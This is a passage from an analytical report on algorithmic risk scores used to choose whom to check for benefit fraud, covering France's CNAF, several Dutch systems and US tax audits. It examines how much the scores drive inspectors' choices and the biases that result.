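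| Checks in 2024 | Total | Share that came from the score |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 31.5 million | 0.5% |
| Checks by staff | 2.5 million | 6.5% |
| On-site checks | 91,000 | 46% |

The first line of the table consists mostly of automatic corrections. No inspector chooses these households, so they have no bearing on whether the score or a person decides whom to check. Desmoulins uses the second line, and CNAF correctly calls 6.5% a minority, but that line is mostly requests for documents. The last line is the relevant one for someone worried about inspectors' home visits.

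On-site checks, which take place in the claimant's home or at the local office, made up 0.3% of all checks in 2025 but found a third of the overpaid money. The average on-site check changed the household's payments by €5,730, compared with €470 for a check on documents and €16 for an automatic one.

The score-based share of on-site checks may be higher than 46%. CNAF also says that a third of its 166,000 score-based checks were on site, which would be about 55,000, or 61% of all on-site checks. If 46% is right, a quarter of the score-based checks were on site. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh claims that most score-based checks are on site, but neither of CNAF's figures supports this.

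### Who had a check within twelve months

In its defence of February 2025, CNAF gave a table of how many households at each score had not been checked a year later. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh uses the same figures to show how many had been checked.

| Score | Had a check within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

CNAF uses the table to show that inspectors have a real choice, since 37% of the households with the highest scores were not checked. Its opponents use the table to show that households with higher scores are more likely to be checked. Both readings fit the figures, but neither shows how inspectors use the list.

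The 2.5 million checks by staff would reach 18% of households in a year if no household had more than one. So households in the top band were at least three and a half times as likely to be checked as the average household, if the table covers the same kinds of check. But the table doesn't separate the kinds. A household with a high score is also more likely to have an inconsistency in its file, and an official may have written to it for that reason without ever opening a datamining list. This makes the score look more influential than it is at the lower end. Combining the kinds of check may also hide the score's influence on home visits, which are a small part of the total.

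The table also combines all the offices, which can make it look as if inspectors chose freely when they were strictly following the list. If every inspector in the two-office example followed the list exactly, all the households between 0.82 and 0.91 would be checked in one town and none in the other. A national table would show 50% for that range, and a reader might conclude that inspectors had weighed each case and passed over half. Distinguishing the two situations would require a separate table for each office.

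Another reason for caution is the minimum interval between score-based checks. Until March 2026 it was 18 months if the last check had changed nothing, and 12 months otherwise. A household that always scored above 0.9 and was always in order would be checked in only two out of every three twelve-month periods, even if an inspector went back as soon as the rule allowed. In the third it would count as unchecked, although nobody had decided to leave it alone. The interval can't explain all of the 37%, since many high scorers have an overpayment and can be checked again after 12 months. It could explain a fair part, unless CNAF left recently checked households out of the table.

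The working group wants CNAF to repeat the count for the new model after a few months. The interval between score-based checks on the same household is now 24 months, so a household would have one in only half of twelve-month periods. The share of high scorers without a check could therefore rise even if inspectors follow the list as closely as before.

### The top 1%

The minutes of CNAF's own working group contain stronger evidence about the order of the list. According to the minutes, inspectors check almost all of the top 1% because the software sorts the files by descending score.

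The same minutes cite the 37% as a reason to believe that the decisions aren't automatic. The two statements can both be true if the band from 0.9 to 1 contains more than the top 1% of households. Suppose it contained the top 2%, and inspectors checked 95% of the top 1% and 31% of the next 1%. The average would be 63%, as in CNAF's table, and nearly all the unchecked households would be outside the top 1%.

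The number of checks supports the same conclusion. The top 1% is about 138,000 households. If inspectors checked nearly all of them from the list in a year, they would use about 130,000 of the 166,000 score-based checks, leaving about 36,000 for everyone else. This is a rough guide, because scores change every month and households move in and out of the top 1%.

CNAF's statistics on the households are also consistent with inspectors spending most of their time at the very top of the list. Under the old model, single parents made up 43% of the top 5% of scores and 49% of the top 1%. They made up 49% of the households with score-based checks in 2024. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh makes a weaker argument from the same statistics. He says that most groups' share of the top 5% roughly matches their share of score-based checks, and takes this as confirmation that the score drives the checks. But score-based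 checks start from the list by definition, so the shares would be similar even if inspectors picked names from the list at random.

For a household in the top 1%, the score almost determines whether a check takes place. An inspector still has to open the check and could choose not to because of something in the file or a long drive, but apparently seldom does. The chance of a check falls at lower scores, but the records don't show why. Inspectors may be using their judgment or running out of time, or different offices may stop at different scores.

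It would also help to know whom inspectors would check without the list. CNAF told the ethics committee in October 2025 that the score may prevent a selection based only on inspectors' own criteria, which could be biased. That is a fair point, and CNAF could test it by comparing score-based checks with checks that inspectors choose themselves. It plans to publish the share of files still unchecked after several months, by score and by group of claimants. It would learn much more if it also split the figures by office, counted only score-based checks, and left out households that inspectors weren't yet allowed to check again.

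### Expecting to find something

There is much less evidence on whether the score also affects the result of a check. It comes mostly from a study that CNAF commissioned, *Politique de contrôle et lutte contre la fraude dans la branche Famille* (2016), by the sociologist Vincent Dubois with Morgane Paris and Pierre-Edouard Weill. In a passage that Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes, Dubois observes that inspectors tend to treat the selection of a file as a presumption of fraud and investigate accordingly.

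A member of staff explained to the researchers that an inspector has a question to answer when a file has an inconsistency, such as why two income figures differ, but a high score gives her only a probability. Some colleagues reacted by thinking "if I'm here, it's because there's something" and felt they had to find it, said the staff member, who added that the model can also pick files with nothing wrong.

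An inspector who arrives expecting to find fraud presumes more than the score predicts. Only 7% of score-based checks in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

The study is good evidence that some inspectors thought this way, since they had little reason to invent it. It doesn't show that they recorded errors or frauds they would otherwise have let pass. An inspector who feels obliged to find something may simply search harder and find real overpayments. The account also comes from one person describing colleagues, and dates from 2016 or earlier, when CNAF used an older model.

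CNAF has since introduced rules that should limit the effect. In 2016 it brought in a national protocol for on-site checks, setting out the investigations inspectors must make in every case, and built it into the software. Staff also follow a formal procedure before they classify a case as fraud. The protocol can make two inspectors ask for the same bank statements, but it has less influence on whether they believe the claimant's explanation of a transfer.

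In 2025, 12% of the money corrected by on-site checks went to claimants who had received too little, compared with 20% for document checks. Inspectors who expect fraud might well overlook underpayments, but these figures don't show whether they do. About half of the on-site checks come from a model that searches only for overpayments, so one would expect a low figure even from open-minded inspectors.

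### Hiding the score

According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's second brief, CNAF replied in its January 2026 defence that inspectors have no direct access to the scores. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh answers that this makes no difference, because CNAF also says in the defence that the files are sorted by score. In its press kit, CNAF says that inspectors use the scores. This and the defence can both be true if inspectors use the scores only through the order of the list.

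Hiding the scores does very little to change whom inspectors decide to check if the list is still sorted by score. An inspector who starts with the first name is following the score whether or not she can see it. She also loses some useful information. If the tenth file scores 0.96 and the eleventh 0.78, she might reasonably treat them differently, but she can't see that gap on a list without numbers.

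Hiding the score could keep it from influencing an inspector's conclusion, as long as she also doesn't know why she was given the file. The inspectors in Dubois's study didn't need the exact number to become suspicious; knowing that a household had a high score was enough. Anyone working from a datamining list already knows that the households on it scored high. To remove the suspicion, an office would have to have one person choose the files and another carry out the checks. The inspector would get score-based, random and other cases mixed together, without labels.

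Hiding from inspectors which cases came from the risk-score list would be easier at CNAF than in many inspectorates. A tax inspector may need to know that customs records contradict a firm's declaration, so that she knows where to look. CNAF's score doesn't provide that kind of lead, and the protocol already requires inspectors to examine the household's whole situation, so a CNAF inspector would lose little by not knowing that a case came from the list. Cases that start from an inconsistency are harder to disguise, since the inspector has to resolve it. The person who chooses the files would also have to plan the inspectors' routes.

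CNAF could use records it already collects to find out whether it needs this safeguard. Households in its yearly random draw also have scores, and two years of random checks would include about 600 households from the top 5%. An analyst could compare them with households that had the same scores but that inspectors checked because of the list. If inspectors found long overpayments in 60% of the random cases and 75% of the listed ones, the difference would be too large to be due to chance.

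She would have to make sure the two groups had the same kind of check, because a home visit uncovers more than a letter. Inspectors may also use what they know about a file when they choose from the list, which would raise the hit rate of the listed cases even if the checks themselves were unbiased. To rule that out, she could use only the top 1%, because inspectors check nearly everyone in that group. But two years of random checks include only about 120 such households, so she would need several more years of data to detect a small difference.

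## Investigations of Dutch benefit and student grant checks

Most of the French figures come from CNAF itself. In the Netherlands, journalists, auditors, the data protection authority and parliament have investigated four systems in which officials used a score to help choose whom to check.

| System | Basis of the score | What happened to high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits, from 2013 | A self-learning model that used nationality among other things | An official reviewed the application |
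| Rotterdam welfare, 2017–2021 | A model with 315 inputs | The city invited recipients to an interview |
| Student grants, 2012–2023 | Education, age and distance from parents | Staff went down the list and chose whom to visit |
| Amsterdam welfare, 2023 pilot | A model with 15 inputs | An enforcement officer decided whether to investigate |

### Childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International describes the risk classification model that the authority used to score applications. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The official wasn't told why an application had scored high, and so had to look for a fault without knowing what kind to expect.

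The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as an input. The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. A parent without Dutch nationality can be entitled to the benefit, and the official could not see that nationality had raised the score.

According to Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), the authorities wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud in the scandal that brought down the government. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number at nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Neither total shows how many the model had selected, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the extent of its role remains unclear. In the case that the National Ombudsman examined in 2017, officials had stopped payments to more than 200 families because they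 suspected the families' childminding agency, not because of a score.

Much of the damage came from the rules for reclaiming benefits. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family received €9,000, had to pay €1,500 of the costs itself and could prove only €1,200 of that. Repayment in proportion to the unproven costs would have been about €260, but under the all-or-nothing rule the family had to repay the full €9,000. The model affected who was reviewed, but a family chosen at random would have received the same demand.

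Amnesty also describes a demand that the fraud teams cover their costs from the money they recovered. Under the all-or-nothing rule, even a small error could lead to a large repayment, so the teams gained from finding almost any fault. This would have given officials a reason to search high-scoring applications for a missing receipt even if they didn't trust the model, although in theory a target in euros draws inspectors away from the highest scores.

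The 2024 parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. The scandal is often cited as a warning about algorithms, and it is a good warning about using nationality in them. It is poor evidence of how far a score decides who is checked, because officials also chose families in other ways.

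### Rotterdam

Rotterdam scored each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and treated the top 10%, about 3,000 people, as high risk. It investigated about 1,000 of them a year. The model selected at most a third of the people the city checked each year. The city chose others by theme, such as single men in a certain neighbourhood, in response to tips, or at random.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, the list of inputs and eventually the model through records requests. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead, but it accidentally included the data, without names, in the files behind the charts. The journalists could therefore run the city's model on real records.

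Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) tested the effect of gender using two copies of the records, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference between a person's two scores had to come from the gender input. It tested the other inputs the same way and also compared groups using the unaltered records. Parents were slightly more than twice as likely as people without children to score in the top 10%, and people who hadn't met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely as those who had.

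The reporters also tested how changing an imaginary recipient's characteristics affected their rank. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th from the bottom, and people above about 27,000 risked a check. Changing the man to a woman added 4,542 places, two children added 2,134, and the end of a long relationship added 3,267. This put her about 240 places below the threshold, and trouble paying bills added another 1,959, which took her over it. The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, because the model combines 500 decision trees, which can apply different tests to men and women.

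A second imaginary recipient, a migrant who spoke Arabic and no Dutch and shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood, reached about 25,500. He crossed the threshold for selection when his caseworker doubted that he would find a job in Rotterdam. Caseworkers' judgments supplied 54 of the 315 inputs. One input showed only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The manual for recording these judgments didn't mention the risk score, and some caseworkers influenced the selection without knowing it.

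Age was the model's strongest input, and younger people scored higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched their share of recipients. This is an extreme case of the problem with training only on people who were checked. With so few cases, any pattern the model found among young people could easily be an accident of past selection.

The journalists couldn't establish whether the groups with high scores also had more errors, because the city wouldn't release results by group. Their tests are good evidence that the model placed parents and people with poor Dutch higher on the list, but they can't show how much of that difference was mistaken.

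Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, replied that human consultants always assessed the people the algorithm flagged and decided whether to remove benefits. But the consultants saw people only after the city had invited them. One woman the model selected in 2021 had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators found nothing wrong but took more than five months to close the case, the Pulitzer Center reports. The reporting doesn't show whether consultants could see the scores, and it mentions no target for errors or money recovered.

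Another man, who successfully fought a €6,000 claim in court, asked for his scores and learned that the model hadn't selected him. His score was in the top 15%, but the city had picked him as part of a check on single men. His case shows that a person with a high score may have been checked for another reason.

As with childcare benefits, penalties depended on the rules as well as on who was checked. Rotterdam issued 2,400 benefit penalties in 2019 and 749 in 2021. It kept using the model for at least half of 2021, so the end of scoring can't explain most of the fall. Since 2020 the city had been making its system easier to navigate, and it relaxed its rules on gifts from relatives. The pandemic may also have reduced the number of penalties.

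The city stopped using the model in 2021 after the Rotterdam Court of Audit, its public spending watchdog, warned of biased results. The auditors also criticised the city for not evaluating whether its algorithms were better than the human methods they had replaced. Without that comparison, neither the city nor its critics could say whether consultants would have chosen a fairer list.

### Student grants

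DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gives a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim the larger grant while still living at home. To find them, DUO gave every recipient a score from 0 to 180 based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Younger students, those in vocational education and those registered close to their parents scored higher.

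Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) describes how a staff member then went down a regional list in order of score and picked students to check, following work instructions. She left out student houses and care institutions, and looked for signs such as too many residents for the size of a home or registration with relatives. She also considered the distance from the parents' address, which the score already included. Outside inspectors then made the home visits, and DUO decided whether to withdraw the grant.

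Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias, had anonymous group figures from Statistics Netherlands on where students and their parents were born. It could therefore measure the disparity both after the risk score and after manual selection, which is rarely possible. The table covers students who received the grant in February 2014. Its last column compares students with a non-European background to students of Dutch origin in the same risk category.

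| Risk category | Students | Chosen for a check | Share chosen | Relative chance, non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42,800 | 2,400 | 5.6% | 5.5 times |
| Low | 171,810 | 640 | 0.4% | 1.8 times |
| Unknown | 34,050 | 140 | 0.4% | 2.3 times |

(These rows add up to 3,180 chosen students, but elsewhere the same analysis gives 2,810.)

A high-risk student was about 15 times as likely to be chosen for a check as a low-risk one. Staff did not choose 94% of the high-risk students, and about a quarter of those they did choose came from the other two categories. The score strongly influenced who was checked, but staff still had a great deal of choice, far more than inspectors in France seem to have over the top 1%.

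Staff increased the disparity when they chose whom to check. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be placed in a high-risk category, and 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a check. In 2019, they were 0.9 times as likely to be placed in a high-risk category and 3.6 times as likely to be chosen. The high-risk ratio was lower in 2019 partly because DUO had no address for the parents of many students born outside Europe, which put those students in the unknown category. Children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented among the high scores.

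Staff started at the top of the list, and "high risk" covers a wide range of scores, so the order of the list might explain some of the increase. It can't explain most of it, because students with a non-European background made up 43.5% of the very highest category but 73.9% of the high-risk students whom staff chose. Even among students at the lowest vocational levels who were registered within a kilometre of their parents, only 57.5% had a non-European background.

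Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggests that the instructions may have caused the disparity. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a review for the education ministry, notes that students without a migration background are heavily overrepresented in student houses. An official who skips every student house will therefore skip many of these students, even if she is not prejudiced. The 2014 figures also look like selective adherence, since staff seem to have followed high scores more readily for one group. But in 2019 the relative chance was larger for low-risk students (4.2 times) than for high-risk ones (3.6 times), though staff chose only 60 low-risk students.

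PwC reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It had no data on students' origins, so it compared neighbourhoods with many and few residents with a migration background. It divided the chance of selection in neighbourhoods with few such residents by the chance in those with many, and counted a result below 80% as disproportionate. Results fell below 80% most consistently for the desk review, in which staff chose whom to visit, and only in some years for the risk score.

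According to PwC, a few employees analysed the data, selected students and decided on their grants, with little internal control, and nobody could reproduce how they had selected the students. DUO's annual reports to the ministry were mainly financial, which PwC concludes implicitly steered the work towards the share of grants that DUO converted to the lower rate for students living at home. This was a weaker incentive than a formal target, but it would have rewarded staff for finding misuse and not for clearing a student.

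DUO concluded that a student had misused the grant in about 44% of the visits in 2014. PwC found a lower rate of misuse for 2012 to 2023, when 69% of the students selected for follow-up had done nothing wrong. Staff told PwC that they kept searching the same groups partly to deter misuse, but PwC found no document instructing them to do so.

The results by group are harder to interpret. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing. But Algorithm Audit's figures also imply that about 60% of visits to them led to a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% for everyone else, and that in 2019 the shares were about half and a third. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mostly to excessive checking, which can explain the number but not why a larger share of visits led to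 a finding.

Misuse may have been more common in this group, or staff may have had better clues about which of these students to visit. Inspectors and staff may also have been quicker to conclude that a student with a non-European background was lying. PwC quotes 2013 minutes that mention "a certain prejudice" in the outside inspectors' reports that then affected DUO's process. But Algorithm Audit found that objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin. DUO's random samples were too small to distinguish between these explanations.

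The scandal began in 2023, when lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had assisted in these cases had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit's first report. That figure is less reliable because the clients of a few lawyers may not resemble everyone DUO accused. Later official data confirmed the broad pattern, with students with a non-European background making up 79% to 85% of those who objected in the four years examined.

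DUO could have discovered the problem much earlier. PwC found a document from February 2010, before the checks began, which noted that the selection was picking out mainly vocational students with names that didn't sound Dutch. A handover document that June included a warning about minority groups, which was missing from the next version. The education minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak to justify including type of education in the score.

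The data protection authority concluded that the score had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background and that its criteria had no objective justification, the trade publication Computable reports. The minister apologised in the Tweede Kamer and, in a written answer to its members, said he regretted that manual selection had strengthened the bias. The government later decided to reverse the fines and repayments from the risk-based checks of 2012 to June 2023, for an expected 10,000 students.

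### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these scandals when it designed its own model, Smart Check. Caseworkers there read every application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped Smart Check would help it investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people from having to repay money.

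The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It flagged every application with a score above 0.56, and staff could see which data had led to the flag. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own description in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the decision. Staff who handled unflagged applications could still send one to enforcement. The city also wrote instructions and gave training against automation bias. At DUO, by contrast, the same few people chose which students to check and decided their cases.

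Before using the model on live cases, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the error rates for the first version, which show how much the results depend on the choice of measure.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
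|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

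The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the model wrongly flagged more men and foreigners. Of the four investigations, this one came closest to recording whom officials choose to check when they have no score.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in the training data. Applications that had needed investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For applications that had been in order, it did the reverse. Most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared, but a gap the city hadn't tested for, between parents and people without children, grew.

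In a pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and the share of flagged applications that needed investigation hardly changed. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged.

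The model probably flagged too many applications because its cut-off was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%. A model trained on so many problem cases will give ordinary applications scores that are too high, so Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this part of the problem. Ranking the applications and checking a fixed number from the top would also have avoided the extra investigations.

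The reversal of the bias is less certain, because the published accounts don't include the numbers needed to tell whether it was due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% excess would then mean 98 women against 80 men, which could easily be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same excess would be unlikely to be chance.

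The two accounts also disagree about how the model was compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a human would review the same applications as the model, which then proved no better than a caseworker. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the usual selection during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If that is right, the finding that the model was no better rests on caseworkers' results from an earlier period with different applicants.

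In either case, human judgment determined which flags counted as mistakes. An enforcement officer made more suspicious by the flag could have agreed that a sound application needed investigating, which would have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sending the officers a mix of flagged and unflagged applications, without telling them which were which, would have removed this problem.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year of testing, but accepted that the city couldn't definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, had opposed the experiment from the start. It argued that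 scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to check, although its own analysis had found that their choices were also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described this as a decision in its own right. It was defensible, since the model found no more errors than caseworkers did and flagged more people. But the city had not corrected the caseworkers' bias when it stopped using the model.

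### Choosing without the score

Investigators can reconstruct a model, read instructions and measure who is checked, but they can't find out whom the same officials would have chosen with a different list. DUO's staff always started from the scores, so the list may have contributed to the large disparity in their choices, even though its order doesn't explain most of it. An official who has just gone through 50 students registered near their parents may come to regard that as the typical sign of misuse. Or she may have believed it already, since DUO based the score on practical experience.

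DUO could easily have tested this because it already divided its lists by region. In a few regions, it could have put the students in random order and hidden their scores while keeping the instructions the same. If staff there had still chosen students with a non-European background six times as often, the scores would have contributed little to the disparity. A smaller disparity would have shown that the list was influencing the staff judgment meant to correct it.

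After the first press reports in 2023, DUO stopped using the score and checked only random samples of students while the reviews were under way. Because the samples were random, they can't show whom the staff would have picked.

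## How the choice of target changes who is checked

DUO's staff chose which students to visit from a scored list. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, software rather than staff selects the tax returns for most audits of people who claim the main US tax credit for low earners. These audits can therefore show what happens when an agency changes what the score predicts, but not how often staff override a score.

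### Tax credits and undeclared income

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers, including those who owe no tax. Parents can claim much more than people without children if the child is related to them and lives with them for over half the year. About three quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014 came from a programme called the Dependent Database. According to the news site FedScoop, the programme flags returns using a set of rules, and a machine-learning model then gives the flagged returns a risk score. Most of these audits are letters asking for proof, and the IRS usually holds back the refund until the case is closed.

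*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares how often the IRS audits black taxpayers and other taxpayers. It uses 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for 2014, along with 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS picked at random and examined almost line by line.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They assumed that these three are unrelated among people of the same race. By Bayes' rule,

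odds of being black = base odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighbourhood is among black people with how common it is among everyone else. About 12% of Americans are black, so the base odds that someone is black are 12 to 88, or 0.14. If their first name is twice as common among black people, their surname three times and their neighbourhood four times, the odds that they are black rise to 3.3, a probability of 77%.

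The researchers estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts a person with a 0.77 probability of being black as 0.77 of a black taxpayer and 0.23 of another taxpayer. It understates the gap if the IRS audits black taxpayers more often than others with similar names and neighbourhoods. The other method fits a straight line to the audit rates and compares its values at probabilities of 0 and 1. It overstates the gap if the IRS audits people with high probabilities more often for other reasons, such as low income. Records of about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers who had stated their race when registering to vote suggest that both conditions hold, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

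By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a rate 2.9 times as high. By the higher estimate, the rate was 4.7 times as high. Part of the gap arises because black taxpayers claim the earned income tax credit (EITC) more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people. But among EITC claimants alone, black taxpayers were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited.

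The software doesn't use race, so Elzayn and colleagues investigated what it was predicting. The software's method is confidential, but public documents describe the Dependent Database as a way to find people who don't qualify for credits. The researchers trained one model to predict the dollars of overclaimed credits on a return and another to predict all underreported tax, including tax on undeclared income. They had each model select 1.45% of EITC claimants, the share the IRS audited. They also worked out whom the IRS would select if it knew the true amounts.

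| Basis of selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreported tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True underreported tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Predicting overclaimed credits produced almost the same racial gap in audits as the IRS's real selection, and predicting all underreported tax reversed it. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim. Elzayn and colleagues think family structure contributes to this, since the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child they help support. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from business owners who declared so little of their income that they seemed to qualify for the credit, and these owners were disproportionately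 not black.

About nine in ten returns selected by either predictive model contained some underreporting, but the average amount was $5,952 with the model for credits and $10,164 with the model for all tax. An agency that tracked only its hit rate would hardly notice the difference between the models, although they select very different people.

The type of error the models predicted affected the racial gap more than whether they predicted its dollar amount or only its presence. Elzayn and colleagues had the models predict only whether a return contained an error of at least $100. This narrowed the gap when the models looked for errors in credits, but shifted selection towards black claimants when they looked for all underreported tax.

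Prediction errors probably matter too, because the gap is wider when taxpayers are selected by predicted credit overclaims than by true ones. Birth records more often lack the father's details for children claimed by black taxpayers, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that a father is entitled to claim the child.

The IRS has reasons to concentrate on credits. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the share of EITC money paid out improperly rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, although many of the errors are honest mistakes. The audits are also quick, and in 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to more enforcement to preserve the credit's funding. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

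### Counting errors, dollars or returns on spending

The income groups that get audited depend heavily on whether a model predicts if a taxpayer made an error or how many dollars of tax they underreported. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used the IRS's random audits to simulate selection from all taxpayers. They defined an error as more than $200 of underreported tax. Each model selected 0.644% of taxpayers, about 1.1 million people a year.

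| Model | Hit rate | Tax found per year | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model similar to the IRS's traditional method | 87.2% | $6.1 billion | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest predicting an error | 96.5% | $3.1 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest predicting dollars | 76.7% | $10.2 billion | $0.50 billion |

A random forest combines many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns than the simple model. When it predicted errors, it had the best hit rate but found the least tax, and it selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. High earners misreport more often and by larger amounts, but their errors are harder to predict. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing $1,000 and another has a 60% chance of owing $40,000. Ranking them by the chance of an error puts the first taxpayer on top, while ranking them by expected dollars puts the second on top, with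 $24,000 compared to $950.

A model that predicts dollars would lead to about 262,000 audits a year that found no substantial error, compared with about 39,000 for the same kind of model predicting errors. These audits would fall more on people with high incomes, who can better afford an accountant, but an in-person audit also takes more of their time than one done by letter.

Black and colleagues also tried to correct the error-predicting model by requiring it to treat income groups more equally. Two of the three versions they tested found only $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion in tax. Changing what the model predicted worked much better, because it moved audits towards high earners and increased the amount found.

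But an agency with a fixed budget may care more about the return on each dollar it spends. According to Elzayn and colleagues, auditing an EITC return costs about $370 in staff time if it reports substantial business income, and $23 if it doesn't. Switching the target from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax would raise the share of audits that are the more expensive kind from 3% to 93%. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits until it had more staff with the right training.

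Black and colleagues simulated choosing tax audits on a budget of $125 million. When they ranked returns by the expected result per dollar of audit cost, almost all the audits went to people with low incomes, even with the model that predicted dollar amounts. Audits in the top tenth of incomes could cost 41 times as much as the cheapest ones.

The simulation probably exaggerates the return on cheap audits. Its costs come from ordinary audits, many of them letters, but its results come from random audits in which examiners checked nearly the whole tax return and could find problems that a letter about one child would miss, such as an unreported second job. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used the IRS's internal accounts and enforcement records and found the opposite pattern. They estimate that an extra dollar spent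 on audits brings in more than $12 from people above the 90th income percentile and $5 from people below the median. Their evidence is better for judging what real audits bring in, and it suggests that a target for the return on audit spending doesn't have to direct audits towards the poor.

Letters can also make an agency's decisions look better than they are. If a claimant doesn't reply, the IRS generally refuses the credit. In a study that Black and colleagues cite, up to 75% of EITC audits by mail ended with a finding against the claimant because the letter wasn't delivered, the claimant didn't reply or the reply was insufficient. Elzayn and colleagues note that silence doesn't necessarily mean someone was ineligible, and that it is more common among black taxpayers. But an unanswered letter counts as a hit, saves money and takes little staff time, so it helps an agency meet almost any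 of these targets.

The type of audit may also affect whether people pay correctly in later years. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance, while audits by mail sometimes reduce it. A target based on this year's receipts does not count that effect.

### What the IRS has changed

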